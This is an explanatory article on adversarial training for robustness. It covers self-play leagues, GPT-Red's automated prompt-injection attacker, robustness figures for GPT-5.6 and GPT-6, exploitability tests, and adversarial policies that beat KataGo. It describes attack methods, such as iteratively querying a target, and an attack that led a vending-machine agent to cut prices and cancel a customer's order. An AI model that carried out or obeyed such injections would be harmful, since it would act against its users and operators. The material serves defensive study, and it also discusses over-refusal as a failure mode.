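$$\gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

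Here Φ scores how promising a state is, s and s′ are the states before and after an action, and γ is the discount on future rewards. The intermediate scores cancel when the extra rewards are discounted and added up over an episode, so the extra reward can speed up learning without changing which policy is best. Several learning algorithms can also propose responses in each round. The table can therefore be used to compare defence algorithms, because each defender faces attackers trained specifically to beat it and its rivals, rather than one scripted opponent.

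### Halls of fame

Training against old opponents without computing a payoff table takes less computation. In *New Methods for Competitive Coevolution*, Rosin and Belew (1997) saved the best individual from every generation in a *hall of fame*. New individuals competed against the current opposing population and a random sample of its past champions. Storage grows by one model per generation, but the number of contests per individual can stay fixed.

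Saving past attacks isn't enough to help the three-filter defender. Once the hall of fame contains all three attacks, every filter lets through 50% of them on average, so no filter is better than another. Suppose a fourth filter, D, stops all three attacks. Filters B and D both score perfectly against attack B, so training against that attack alone doesn't favour D. Against the hall of fame, D lets nothing through, while the other filters still let through 50%. Saved opponents therefore help training select a filter that is better overall, provided one exists and training can find it.

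The method has no general convergence guarantee, and random sampling wastes contests on opponents that every new individual already beats.

### The AlphaStar league

League training chooses the opponents more carefully. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019) used it for AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II, in *Grandmaster Level in StarCraft II Using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. The league stores frozen copies of agents throughout training and contains three kinds of learner:

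- *Main agents* are the players the developers want. They face each other as well as past members of the league.
- *Main exploiters* look for weaknesses in the current main agents.
- *League exploiters* look for weaknesses that the whole league shares.

Exploiters don't need to be good all-round players. The program resets the main exploiters to their starting weights whenever it saves a copy of them, and sometimes resets the league exploiters too. The reset exploiters then search for a new weakness.

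A main agent played 35% of its games in ordinary self-play and 50% against past players from the whole league. The rest went to past opponents it could no longer beat and to old main exploiters. For games against the whole league, the chance of drawing an opponent was proportional to

$$(1 - w)^p$$

where w is the agent's win rate against that opponent and p controls how strongly the choice favours hard opponents. With p = 2, an opponent that the agent beats half the time comes up 25 times as often as one it beats 90% of the time.

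AlphaStar's final league had 12 learners, each trained on 32 of Google's AI chips for 44 days, and produced almost 900 stored players. AlphaStar reached grandmaster level with each of the game's three races and ranked above 99.8% of officially ranked human players. There is no proof that the league approaches an equilibrium, as there is for double oracle with exact responses. The league's exploiters are imperfect best responses, and it samples difficult opponents more often instead of solving the game between stored players.

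### Cyclic and transitive skill

How much a large population helps depends on how much of the game is cyclic. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, split a game's payoffs into two parts. Let φ(v, w) be player v's chance of beating player w minus its chance of losing. In a *transitive* game,

$$\varphi(v, w) = f(v) - f(w)$$

so a single rating f decides every match. Beating the latest opponent then means having a higher rating than it, and therefore beating everyone it beat. Ordinary self-play works well in such games. In a *cyclic* game, every player's average payoff against the whole population is zero, so no player is better overall.

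Most games combine a ranking with a cycle. Suppose player A beats B 80% of the time, B beats C 80% of the time, and A and C are even. If the payoff is the win rate minus the loss rate, these matchups have payoffs of 0.6, 0.6 and 0. Averaging each player's payoffs, including a draw with itself, gives ratings of 0.2 for A, 0 for B and −0.2 for C. The differences between these ratings predict that A beats B by 0.2, B beats C by 0.2 and A beats C by 0.4. Subtracting these predictions from the actual payoffs leaves a rock-paper-scissors cycle, with A ahead of B, B ahead of C and C ahead of A, each by 0.4. The three-filter table has only a cycle, since every filter and every attack averages 50%.

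Balduzzi and colleagues used the split to design a version of PSRO in which each player trains mainly against opponents it already beats. They wanted players to specialise so that the population would cover more of the cycle instead of converging on one style. This version did better than the alternatives on their two resource-allocation games. However, McAleer, Lanier and colleagues (2020) showed in *Pipeline PSRO* that it can fail to reach equilibrium even in a game with a small payoff table.

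*Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) proposes that the games people play are shaped like a spinning top. Height represents skill, and width represents how many styles beat each other in cycles at that level. There are few ways to play very badly or nearly perfectly, but many ways to be mediocre. Training against a population that covers all the styles at one level is useful because any strategy that beats the whole population must be more skilful. A smaller population misses some styles, so a learner can beat it by switching to another style at the same level without becoming more skilful.

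"Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops" reports this shape in games including noughts and crosses, Go and StarCraft II. It also proves that the middle levels of some games can contain cycles too long for any practical population of strategies to cover. It is unknown whether attacks on chatbots have the same shape. One reason for doubt is that people may choose games partly because practice makes them better players, and prompt injection was not chosen for that reason.

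Core War, a programming game from the 1980s, may have a similar structure. Short programs share the memory of a simulated computer and try to make each other crash. In *Digital Red Queen* (2026), Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues at MIT and Sakana AI had a language model write and revise these programs. Each round evolved a new program against all earlier champions, and the winner joined them as an opponent for later rounds. Within each round, the search kept good programs of several behavioural types so that one early success couldn't dominate.

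Programs evolved against a single human-written opponent tended to do poorly against others. When programs evolved against a growing list of past champions, later champions did better against human-written programs they had never trained against. Champions from independent runs also behaved more and more alike, although their code stayed different. The spinning-top model of games would predict this, since it has fewer distinct strategies at high skill levels, but the similarity may also come from the language model the runs shared.

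### Replaying old failures

Storing a prompt takes much less space than storing a whole opponent. *Be Your Own Red Teamer* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents Safety Self-Play, in which one language model plays both attacker and defender. A judge scores each reply from 1 for a refusal or safe redirection to 5 for full compliance with a harmful request. The attacker's reward is (score − 1)/4, and the defender's is 1 minus the attacker's.

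The program keeps two pools of failures. When an attack does badly, it saves the harmful goal for the attacker to try again. When the defender does badly, it saves the attack prompt. It then replays the items with the highest priority:

$$(1 - \bar{r}_i) + c\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{n_i + 1}}$$

Here r̄ᵢ is the latest reward on item i, nᵢ is how many times the program has replayed it, N is the size of the pool and c sets the weight on rarely replayed items. In a pool of 100 with c = 0.5, a prompt with a reward of 0.4 that the program has never replayed gets a priority of 1.67. A harder prompt, with a reward of 0.1 but nine replays, gets 1.24, so the program replays it later.

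An item leaves the pool once its reward passes a threshold. This keeps training focused on unsolved problems, but it protects less against forgetting than a hall of fame does. In the three-filter game, the defender would save attack B, learn filter B and delete the attack. It would then do the same with attack C and then attack A, and the cycle would repeat. A chatbot can learn to resist several attacks at once, so the problem should be milder in practice.

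Wang and colleagues trained on 5,000 harmful goals and tested each defender with six kinds of attack. The table averages the six success rates.

| Version | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 2.0% | 2.1% | 5.3% |
| Replay without the priority rule | 4.2% | 4.0% | 5.6% |
| No replay | 5.1% | 4.6% | 6.5% |
| No shared model for the two roles | 6.2% | 5.9% | 8.0% |

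Before training, the same attacks succeeded 77.7% of the time against the Qwen model. Training without replay therefore produced most of the improvement, although adding replay more than halved the remaining success rate. On Mistral, the priority rule made little difference, and three of the six attacks succeeded slightly more often with it. The last row conflicts with La Malfa and colleagues' argument that sharing weights weakens self-play, since the version without a shared model did worst.

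Nothing in the reward discourages refusing harmless requests. The trained Qwen model refused 25.3% of requests on a test of over-refusal, compared with 29.6% to 36.2% for four other defences, but the comparison leaves out the untrained model. The Qwen model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 79.5% to 72.6%.

### How GPT-Red trains

GPT-Red, OpenAI's attacker, trains against a population of defenders and can test attacks on them before committing to one. In each round, a defender gets an ordinary task, such as answering a question from search results or fixing code. The program picks a place where an outsider could plausibly insert something, such as the body of an email, and gives the attacker a goal, such as making the defender leak private data.

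The attacker has a terminal and a tool that runs the defender on a draft attack and returns the defender's response, feedback from judge models, and often the probabilities of the words in the response. The attacker can revise and retry until it runs out of time, and it can write programs that generate many variants. When it submits a final attack, the training program discards the trial runs, gives a reward of 0 to attacks that break the rules, and inserts valid ones into the defender's task. The attacker is rewarded for reaching the goal, and the defender for resisting the attack and finishing the task. Reinforcement learning then updates both.

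An attacker gains a big advantage if it can test attacks before committing to one. In the three-filter game, an attacker that could try each attack on a fixed filter would always find the one that works. Only a defender that drew a new filter for every message could limit the attacker to a 50% success rate. In an experiment with an attacker that wasn't learning, Wallace and colleagues found that revising one attack over several queries succeeded more often than using the same number of queries on independent attempts.

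GPT-Red's final training run started from GPT-5.5 and mixed in ordinary training tasks to preserve the model's general abilities. The defenders included past models up to GPT-5.5. The paper describes the method as training attacker and defenders simultaneously, but doesn't specify which of these defenders kept learning in the final run.

### One defender or many

GPT-Red's predecessors often had mode collapse in early experiments with a single defender. Wallace and colleagues found that adding defenders with different strengths encouraged the attacker to look for each one's specific weaknesses.

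They tested this by training an early attacker against nine frozen defenders, then replaying the attacks it found for each defender against the other eight. Many attacks didn't transfer well, so the attacker had learned to adapt to its target. This is good evidence that a varied population produces specialised attacks, but it provides little evidence about co-training because the defenders were frozen. The paper also gives no measurements from the single-defender runs for comparison.

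Training against a population also changes what the attacker must retain. An attacker that faces only filter A can always send attack B, but one that might face any of the three filters needs all three attacks and a way to tell the filters apart.

### Progress or a long cycle

Wallace and colleagues studied training in smaller runs, where an attacker tried to make a defender break its developer's instructions. The attack success rate kept rising and falling as the attacker found a strategy, the defender learned to resist it, and the attacker moved on to another. More complex strategies appeared later. Wallace and colleagues describe these dynamics as healthy.

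The success rate in the three-filter game also rises and falls, but neither side makes progress. To tell cycling from progress, you have to compare versions from different times. On one instruction task, Wallace and colleagues tested saved attackers against earlier and later saved defenders. Later attackers did better against almost every version of the defender. An attacker cycling as in the filter game would have done worse against some of the old defenders, so this one was mostly accumulating skill.

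Defenders also became more resistant to attacks outside the training set. They improved fairly steadily, and both faster and further than defenders trained against frozen attackers, with or without the query tool. When only the attacker trained, it became good at beating its own opponent but did worse against others, and it was more likely to collapse onto a few strategies.

Attacks from the final run also transferred to older models, succeeding up to nearly twice as often on earlier GPT-5 models held out from the run. In spinning-top terms, these attacks seem to have become stronger overall rather than cycled between strategies.

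### What GPT-Red can break

In its July 2026 announcement of GPT-Red, OpenAI compared the attacker with people on a copy of a 2025 public prompt-injection competition. The target was GPT-5.1, and the scenarios weren't part of GPT-Red's training. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios and the human contestants in 13%. Much of the gap may come from the query tool, since GPT-5.5 without the tool did about as well as people, and with it did much better. GPT-Red still did best, but Wallace and colleagues caution that people may find kinds of attack it would never produce.

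GPT-Red also attacked a live agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, it made the agent cut an expensive item's price to $0.50, order a new item worth more than $100 for sale at $0.50, and cancel another customer's order. On ten data-theft tasks against a coding agent, GPT-Red did about as well as GPT-5.5 on the easy tasks but kept finding attacks on the harder ones after GPT-5.5 had stopped making progress.

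### The robustness of GPT-5.6

OpenAI finished training GPT-Red before using it to generate attacks for GPT-5.6 to train on, and GPT-Red didn't train further as GPT-5.6 improved. OpenAI had been doing this with weaker attackers for several releases, since GPT-5.2 according to the paper and GPT-5.3 according to the company's announcement. Across releases, the attacker and defender therefore take long turns training, which can lead to cycling if each model learns only from the latest attacker.

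The tests of GPT-5.6 differ in how closely they resemble its training:

| Test | Who wrote the attacks | Result for GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt injections | GPT-Red | 0.05% succeed |
| Copy of the 2025 competition | GPT-Red, querying the model it attacks | Under 4% of attempts succeed |
| Held-out strong attacks, datasets and coding tasks | GPT-Red | Defender fails between 11% and almost 50% of the time |
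| Attacks that imitate the model's own reasoning | An earlier trained attacker | 4.1% succeed, down from 94.8% for GPT-5.1 |
| Saved attacks from the 2025 competition | People | None succeed, after correcting one grading error |

The third row reports a deliberately hard test. Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of a set of attacks, tested it on the stronger half, and excluded all agentic coding from training. Errors in the labels and rewards also prevent any model from getting a perfect score. Even so, the gap between 0.05% and the figure in this row shows how much a result depends on which attacks the test includes.

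Most of the tests use GPT-Red or a closely related attacker. The main exceptions are the competition attacks and Tensor Trust, a set of attacks that people wrote in an online game. GPT-5.6 also did better than GPT-5.1 on Tensor Trust. But people wrote both sets for older models and could not revise them against GPT-5.6. No published test uses an attacker that is both unrelated to GPT-5.6's training and free to adapt to the model.

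Some evidence suggests that GPT-5.6 still resists earlier attacks. The direct-injection tests include attacks saved from several older training runs, and GPT-5.6 beat GPT-5.1 on every set. OpenAI also reports no loss of general ability and says the gains didn't come from refusing legitimate requests, though it gives no over-refusal rates.

Indirect attacks remain the weak point. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives their average success rates as 3.77% against the Sol version of GPT-5.6, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna. At Sol's rate, an attacker making ten independent attempts would have a 32% chance of succeeding at least once.

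### Later models

OpenAI ran new rounds of tests on GPT-6 Astra with its latest internal attackers and described it as significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol. More detailed figures are available for GPT-6 Sol and Luna, which reached ChatGPT users in October 2026. *OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力*, an article by 鲍 on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, reports that GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of attacks in instruction-hierarchy tests and Luna 99.79%. On indirect injections, Sol scored 97.13% and Luna 95.80%. These tests again used GPT-Red's methods.

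If the indirect tests are comparable with those from August, the attack success rate for Sol fell from 3.77% to 2.87% between generations, while the rate for Luna rose from 2.94% to 4.20%. Luna's increase could equally be due to a stronger attacker or a weaker defender. To find out which, OpenAI would have to run the same saved attackers against both generations, as it did with the checkpoints from its smaller runs.

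## Testing whether training has reached an equilibrium

Replaying saved attackers shows whether a defender still resists them, but an equilibrium requires that no attacker could do better than the current one, including attackers that nobody has trained yet. Developers can't test every possible attacker, and the reward curves that training produces may not be an adequate substitute.

### Why a flat reward curve proves little

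Average rewards stop changing when training reaches an equilibrium, but they can also stop changing when training has failed. The attack success rate has stopped changing in each row of the table.

| What has happened | Attack success rate in training | What a new attacker would find |
|---|---|---|
| The players in the two-filter game have reached equilibrium | 50% | Nothing that succeeds more often |
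| Every attack fails, so neither player has anything to learn from | 0% | Possibly many attacks that work |
| The attacker has collapsed onto one attack, which the defender partly blocks | Any steady rate | Possibly other attacks that work better |
| The defender refuses everything | 0% | Nothing |

Bullwinkel and colleagues stopped training AdvGRPO when its reward curves levelled off, but they did not treat the plateau as proof of an equilibrium. The loss curves of generative adversarial networks are no easier to interpret, and *On Characterizing GAN Convergence Through Proximal Duality Gap* (2021) gives this difficulty as the reason researchers looked for other measures of progress.

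Training a new attacker can reveal that the old one was stuck or had collapsed. But a defender that refuses everything may really be at equilibrium, so only a test on harmless requests, not a new attacker, will detect this failure.

### New opponents for frozen players

A better test is to freeze the defender and train new attackers against it from several starting points, with more computing power than the original attacker had, and then to freeze the original attacker and train new defenders against it in the same way. The result is the sum of two improvements: how much the best new attacker improves on the original attacker, and how much the best new defender improves on the original defender.

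Let x and y be the frozen defender and attacker, and x̂ and ŷ the best new ones. The sum of the gains is

$$\big[f(x, \hat{y}) - f(x, y)\big] + \big[f(x, y) - f(\hat{x}, y)\big] = f(x, \hat{y}) - f(\hat{x}, y)$$

If the new players were exact best responses, this would be the exploitability of the frozen pair. Suppose training on the two-filter game stops with a defender that runs filter A 70% of the time and an attacker that uses both attacks equally. Attacks succeed 50% of the time, as they would at equilibrium. But a new attacker that learns to send only attack B succeeds 70% of the time. A new defender gains nothing, because both filters do equally well against an even mixture of attacks. The exploitability is therefore the new attacker's gain, 0.2.

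Now suppose the new attacker stops learning when it sends attack B only 75% of the time. It succeeds 60% of the time, and the estimate is 0.1. No attacker can beat the best response, so an imperfectly trained attacker gives a lower bound on exploitability. A large estimate therefore proves that the players are not at equilibrium, but an estimate of zero doesn't prove that they are.

Measurement noise can instead make the estimate too high. If ten new attackers all have a true success rate of 5% and each makes 100 attempts, the best of them will typically appear to succeed 8% or 9% of the time. Developers can avoid this by choosing the best attacker on one set of attempts and measuring its success rate on another.

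Most chatbot games have separate payoffs for the two players. Each player's gain should then be measured in that player's own payoff, and reporting the two gains separately is clearer because their sum depends on how the designers scaled the rewards.

### Why the starting points matter

*A domain agnostic measure for monitoring and evaluating GANs* (2018) applied this test to generative adversarial networks under the name *duality gap*. The test can miss failed training if the search for a better opponent starts from the current one. *On Duality Gap as a Measure for Monitoring GAN Training* (2020) caused mode collapse and divergence in small networks by changing their learning rates and the order of their updates. In both cases the estimated gap fell to almost zero, as if training had converged. Randomly disturbing the networks before the search kept the estimate above zero when training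 had failed.

The likely cause is vanishing gradients. When one network's gradient has vanished, a copy that starts from the same weights has almost no gradient either, so it doesn't improve and the test measures no gain.

### How much of the exploitability a learned attacker finds

In small games, researchers can compute the true exploitability and check an estimate against it. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues trained neural networks to search for best responses (*Approximate Exploitability*, 2020). The networks found 97% of the true exploitability of an agent trained by ordinary reinforcement learning in the bluffing game Liar's Dice, and 93% in Leduc poker, a simplified poker game.

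Testing with only one kind of attacker can badly underestimate how exploitable a player is. In two-player Texas hold'em, Timbers and colleagues compared their learned attacker with a search program that used a hand-written poker rule. Against a player that always calls, the learned attacker found 69% of the exploitability and the search program found 99%. Against a player that moves at random, the learned attacker found 99% and the search program 65%.

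A strong opponent isn't necessarily a good attacker either. In Leduc poker, a program very close to equilibrium won only 30% of what a best response could have won from the reinforcement-learning agent. The evenly mixing attacker in the two-filter game has the same limitation.

The clearest false negative came from chess, where Timbers and colleagues trained a program and attacked versions of it from different stages of training. The attacker learned to beat an early version but found nothing against later ones, and repeat runs gave similar results. The later versions were still beatable, since the final program, playing without search, lost to the weakest setting of the chess engine Stockfish. Timbers and colleagues think the attacker failed because it never won a game and so had nothing to learn from.

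Exploitability doesn't measure how hard a weakness is to find. A strong chess player with one losing line of play and a player who always resigns both lose every game to a best response. The amount of training the new attackers needed to find a weakness is therefore worth recording too.

Some methods also use this kind of estimate during training. *ApproxED* (2023) trains players to lower their own exploitability, estimated with learned best responses. It outperformed earlier methods on several games with continuous strategies.

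### Breaking a learned encryption scheme

Abadi and Andersen (2016), in *Learning to Protect Communications with Adversarial Neural Cryptography*, made retraining part of their definition of success. One network, Alice, encrypted a 16-bit message with a 16-bit key. A second, Bob, tried to recover the message with the key, and a third, Eve, tried to recover it without the key. Eve trained on two batches for every one that Alice and Bob received.

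Alice and Bob were trained to make Eve get eight of the 16 bits wrong, which is what random guessing gives. If Eve had got all 16 wrong, it could have recovered the message by flipping every bit. A run passed the first test if Bob averaged at most 0.05 wrong bits and Eve more than 7.3.

Fourteen of the 20 runs passed. Abadi and Andersen then froze Alice and Bob and retrained Eve from random weights five times for each of these runs, for up to 250,000 steps each time, and kept the best Eve. The best Eves averaged between 4.67 and 6.97 wrong bits, so in all fourteen runs the message was less secret than it had seemed during training. With a somewhat arbitrary cutoff of six wrong bits, ten of the 20 runs counted as successes.

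Another experiment used public-key encryption, in which anyone can encrypt a message but only Bob has the secret key to decrypt it. In most runs, Alice and Bob seemed to have learned to communicate secretly, but a retrained Eve could often read the messages nearly as well as Bob. In one run, none of the five retrained Eves broke the scheme, but Eve did break it after Alice and Bob trained further.

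Every retrained Eve had the same architecture as the original, so the ten successes show resistance only to one kind of network with limited training. This is far weaker than what cryptographers mean by security.

### Recovering attributes from text

Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, found a similar gap between the adversary used in training and a new one. They trained an encoder to turn tweets into lists of numbers that a classifier could use for a task such as judging sentiment. They also trained an adversary to predict the tweet author's race, gender or age from the same numbers, and trained the encoder to make it fail. The race labels were estimated from dialect and location. The data was balanced, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

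During training, the adversary's accuracy fell to about 50% and stayed there. Elazar and Goldberg then froze the encoder and trained a new attacker with the same architecture on the same data. The table compares the new attacker's accuracy with that of an attacker on an encoder trained without an adversary.

| Encoder's task | Attribute | Trained without an adversary | Trained with an adversary |
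|---|---|---|---|
| Judge sentiment | Race | 64.5% | 56.0% |
| Detect mentions of other users | Race | 71.5% | 63.1% |
| Detect mentions of other users | Gender | 60.1% | 58.5% |
| Detect mentions of other users | Age | 59.4% | 57.3% |

Adversarial training removed more than half of the attacker's advantage over guessing on the sentiment task, but only about a sixth for gender. The attacker's accuracy on the sentiment task rose from 56.0% to 59.7% on tweets the encoder had never seen.

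One likely reason for the gap is that the training adversary had to keep adapting to an encoder that was learning to fool it in particular, while the new attacker trained against a fixed encoder. Elazar and Goldberg found that new attackers could also recover the attributes from the encoder's training tweets, so the encoder had not simply memorised how to hide the attributes in those tweets.

A stronger training adversary helped only in some cases. A larger one didn't improve the sentiment results. Training against five adversaries at once lowered the new attacker's accuracy to 54.8%, but with ten, the encoder couldn't learn its main task.

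### Beating superhuman Go programs

Both of those experiments used small networks, whose weaknesses might simply reflect a lack of skill. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) studies a much stronger defender, KataGo. It is the best freely available Go program, learned by self-play, and plays far better than any human.

The adversary played its training games against a frozen copy of KataGo. It learned only from its own moves, and when it searched ahead it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. Its first opponents were weaker versions of KataGo that did no search, so that it could win some early games, and later opponents were stronger.

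The first adversary was trained with 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo, and it beat KataGo playing without search in 99.9% of games. It won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on a technicality of the scoring rules. After Wang and colleagues added a rule against such passes, this adversary lost all 1,000 games.

Another adversary, trained against the patched program, exploited a more serious weakness by luring KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then capturing the ring. It won 95.7% of games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, enough to make KataGo much stronger than the best human players. Against unpatched KataGo, it won 72% of 50 games even when KataGo examined ten million positions per move. Training the adversary took about 14% as much compute as training KataGo.

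The adversary loses to human amateurs but beats KataGo, which beats those amateurs, so Go still contains a cycle at a skill level where the spinning-top model would predict few. Self-play had never exposed KataGo's weakness because its opponent shared it.

KataGo's developers then began 0.08% of its self-play games from positions in which the attack was under way. By May 2023, the old adversary lost all 50 games against a version that used only a little search. Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further against the new networks, and its win rate rose to 47% against KataGo searching 4,096 positions per move. A developer who had tested only the old adversary would have thought the new training had fixed the weakness.

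### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested whether repeating this process would eventually leave no attacks that worked. In each of nine rounds, they trained KataGo against the latest adversary and then trained that adversary against the improved KataGo. KataGo played 18% of its training games against the adversary and the rest against itself, so it wouldn't forget how to play normally.

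They also tested later official versions of KataGo, which had trained on more attack positions, and a new Go program that used a vision transformer instead of KataGo's convolutional network. They used the transformer to test whether KataGo misjudged large rings because convolutional networks build up a view of the board from small neighbourhoods. The table gives the results of adversaries trained against each finished defender.

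| Defender | Adversary | Positions searched per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | New attack without a ring | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | New ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | New ring attack | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Last adversary in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
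| KataGo after nine rounds | Separately trained adversary | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Original adversary, trained further | 65,536 | 78% |

The separately trained adversary started from an early version of the original adversary, never played against KataGo's intermediate versions, and used less than 5% of the defender's compute. It failed when KataGo searched more deeply, so the nine rounds did make KataGo harder to attack. But the last adversary in the series, which used 26% of the defender's compute, still won 42% of games at a much greater search depth.

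Most of the successful attacks were variations on the ring. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, the team's post about the work, KataGo's developer doubted that the particular variation each adversary found meant much. Human players can easily learn to defend against all these variations. KataGo seems to have learned to recognise specific rings without learning the general idea.

Stopping any one fixed attack took little compute. The bottleneck was finding new attacks to train on, which took 18 times as much compute as the defence. Tseng and colleagues suggest looking for faster ways to train varied adversaries, or using methods such as policy-space response oracles or DeepNash's algorithm that might find new attacks by themselves.

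### A later Go defence

*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tested a more recent network, which mixes convolutional and transformer layers, against the original ring adversary in 720 games from 24 openings that already contained a ring. The mixed network lost 23.91% of the games, compared with 70.44% for a purely convolutional network.

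This is a real improvement against a known attack, but Ju and colleagues didn't train a new adversary against their network. The results for the vision transformer show how much that could matter. It lost only 2.5% of games to the original adversary. After that adversary had trained against it, the transformer lost 78%, even though it was searching far more deeply in those games.

Published defences for language models have done no better. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) adapted their attacks to 12 of these defences and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero.

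### What zero successes can prove

Suppose a new attacker makes n attempts and none succeeds. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that still gives it a 5% chance is the 95% upper bound:

$$(1 - p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

This is the *rule of three*, which drug regulators use to put an upper bound on the frequency of side effects that never appeared in a trial, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains. After 200 failed attempts, the upper bound on the success rate is about 1.5%. That is weak reassurance, because at a success rate of 1.5%, another 200 attempts would have a 95% chance of at least one success.

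Now suppose the true success rate is 0.5%. The chance of at least one success in 200 independent attempts is

$$1 - 0.995^{200} \approx 63\%$$

The other 37% of the time, the test finds nothing. The developer would need about 600 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one success.

Common statistical software can hide this uncertainty. The usual 95% confidence interval, p̂ ± 1.96√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), has zero width when the measured rate p̂ is 0. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) recommends Wilson or Bayesian intervals instead. For no successes in 200 attempts, the Wilson interval runs from 0 to about 1.9%. Its upper limit is slightly higher than the one from the rule of three because the interval allows for error in both directions.

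The rule of three also holds only if the test detects every success. If the judge model misses half of them, the bound doubles to 6/n. Replies to the same prompt tend to succeed or fail together, so repeating 20 prompts ten times each doesn't give 200 independent attempts.

Even a large test bounds the success rate of only the attacker used in it. KataGo's developers could have played thousands of games against the old adversary without learning how often the next one would win.

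### When a few prompts carry most of the risk

An average success rate can also hide a dangerous prompt. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, give each prompt its own probability pᵢ of producing a harmful reply. If users send n prompts once each, the chance of at least one harmful reply is

$$1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n}(1 - p_i)$$

If 999 of 1,000 prompts never work and one works half the time, the average success rate is 0.05%. Sending 100 randomly chosen prompts once each has only a 5% chance of revealing the problem, but an attacker who finds the bad prompt needs two tries on average to succeed.

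Jones and colleagues use small tests to forecast how likely the worst prompt in a much larger set is to cause a harmful reply. They estimate this probability, which is often tiny but not zero, for each prompt in the small test and extrapolate from the ten highest. When they forecast from 900 prompts to 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true risk.

The method assumes that the later prompts come from the same source as the test prompts. This assumption suits forecasts about many ordinary users or a fixed set of attacks, but not about an attacker who studies the defender and invents new attacks.

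### Playing saved versions against each other

A cross-play table pairs saved attackers from every stage of training with saved defenders from every stage. Such tables can help distinguish progress from cycling. Wallace and colleagues made this distinction in GPT-Red's smaller runs by comparing saved versions.

Cross-play tables can miss weaknesses, as the Go experiment shows. With a modest amount of search, each version of KataGo usually beat all the adversaries from earlier rounds, and the adversaries usually beat all earlier versions of KataGo. Both sides were therefore improving rather than cycling. Tseng and colleagues attribute KataGo's continued success against earlier adversaries to its large store of training games, which still held games from every earlier round. Yet a separately trained adversary beat the final version. The cross-play table missed this weakness because it includes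 only strategies that training has already found.

A low number in the table may also reflect a poor attacker. The adversaries from rounds five, six and eight did badly against the versions of KataGo they trained to beat, which made those versions look unusually robust. The last adversary beat all of those versions, so Tseng and colleagues concluded that the earlier adversaries had got stuck during training.

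### Trying unfamiliar kinds of attack

Developers can test whether a defender has learned something general by using kinds of attack that were kept out of training. These tests can change which defender looks best. When Paulus and colleagues used two search programs that write readable prompts, Self-RedTeam's defender failed 37.2% and 40.3% of the time, about four or five times as often as AdvGame's. AdvGame's advantage disappeared when they used a program that searches for unreadable strings.

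Paulus and colleagues also tested AdvGame's defender against the attacker it had trained with, which succeeded 11.3% of the time. The unreadable strings succeeded more than twice as often, so testing against the training attacker alone would have overstated the defender's robustness.

The main limitation is that testers can hold out only the kinds of attack they know about. Attacks that look different may also exploit the same weakness, as the many ring-shaped attacks on KataGo did, so passing several tests may be weaker evidence than it seems. A standard search program may also miss attacks that one adapted to the defender would find.

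### Checking harmless tasks

Tests on harmless requests and ordinary work detect a defender that is safe only because it is useless. They need the same statistical care as attack tests, because a chatbot that refuses none of 200 harmless requests could still have a true refusal rate of about 1.5%.

The choice of requests also affects how much over-refusal a test detects. Among harmless requests, the version of Self-RedTeam without private reasoning mainly refused those that resembled attacks, so a test that used only plainly harmless requests would have missed most of its over-refusal.
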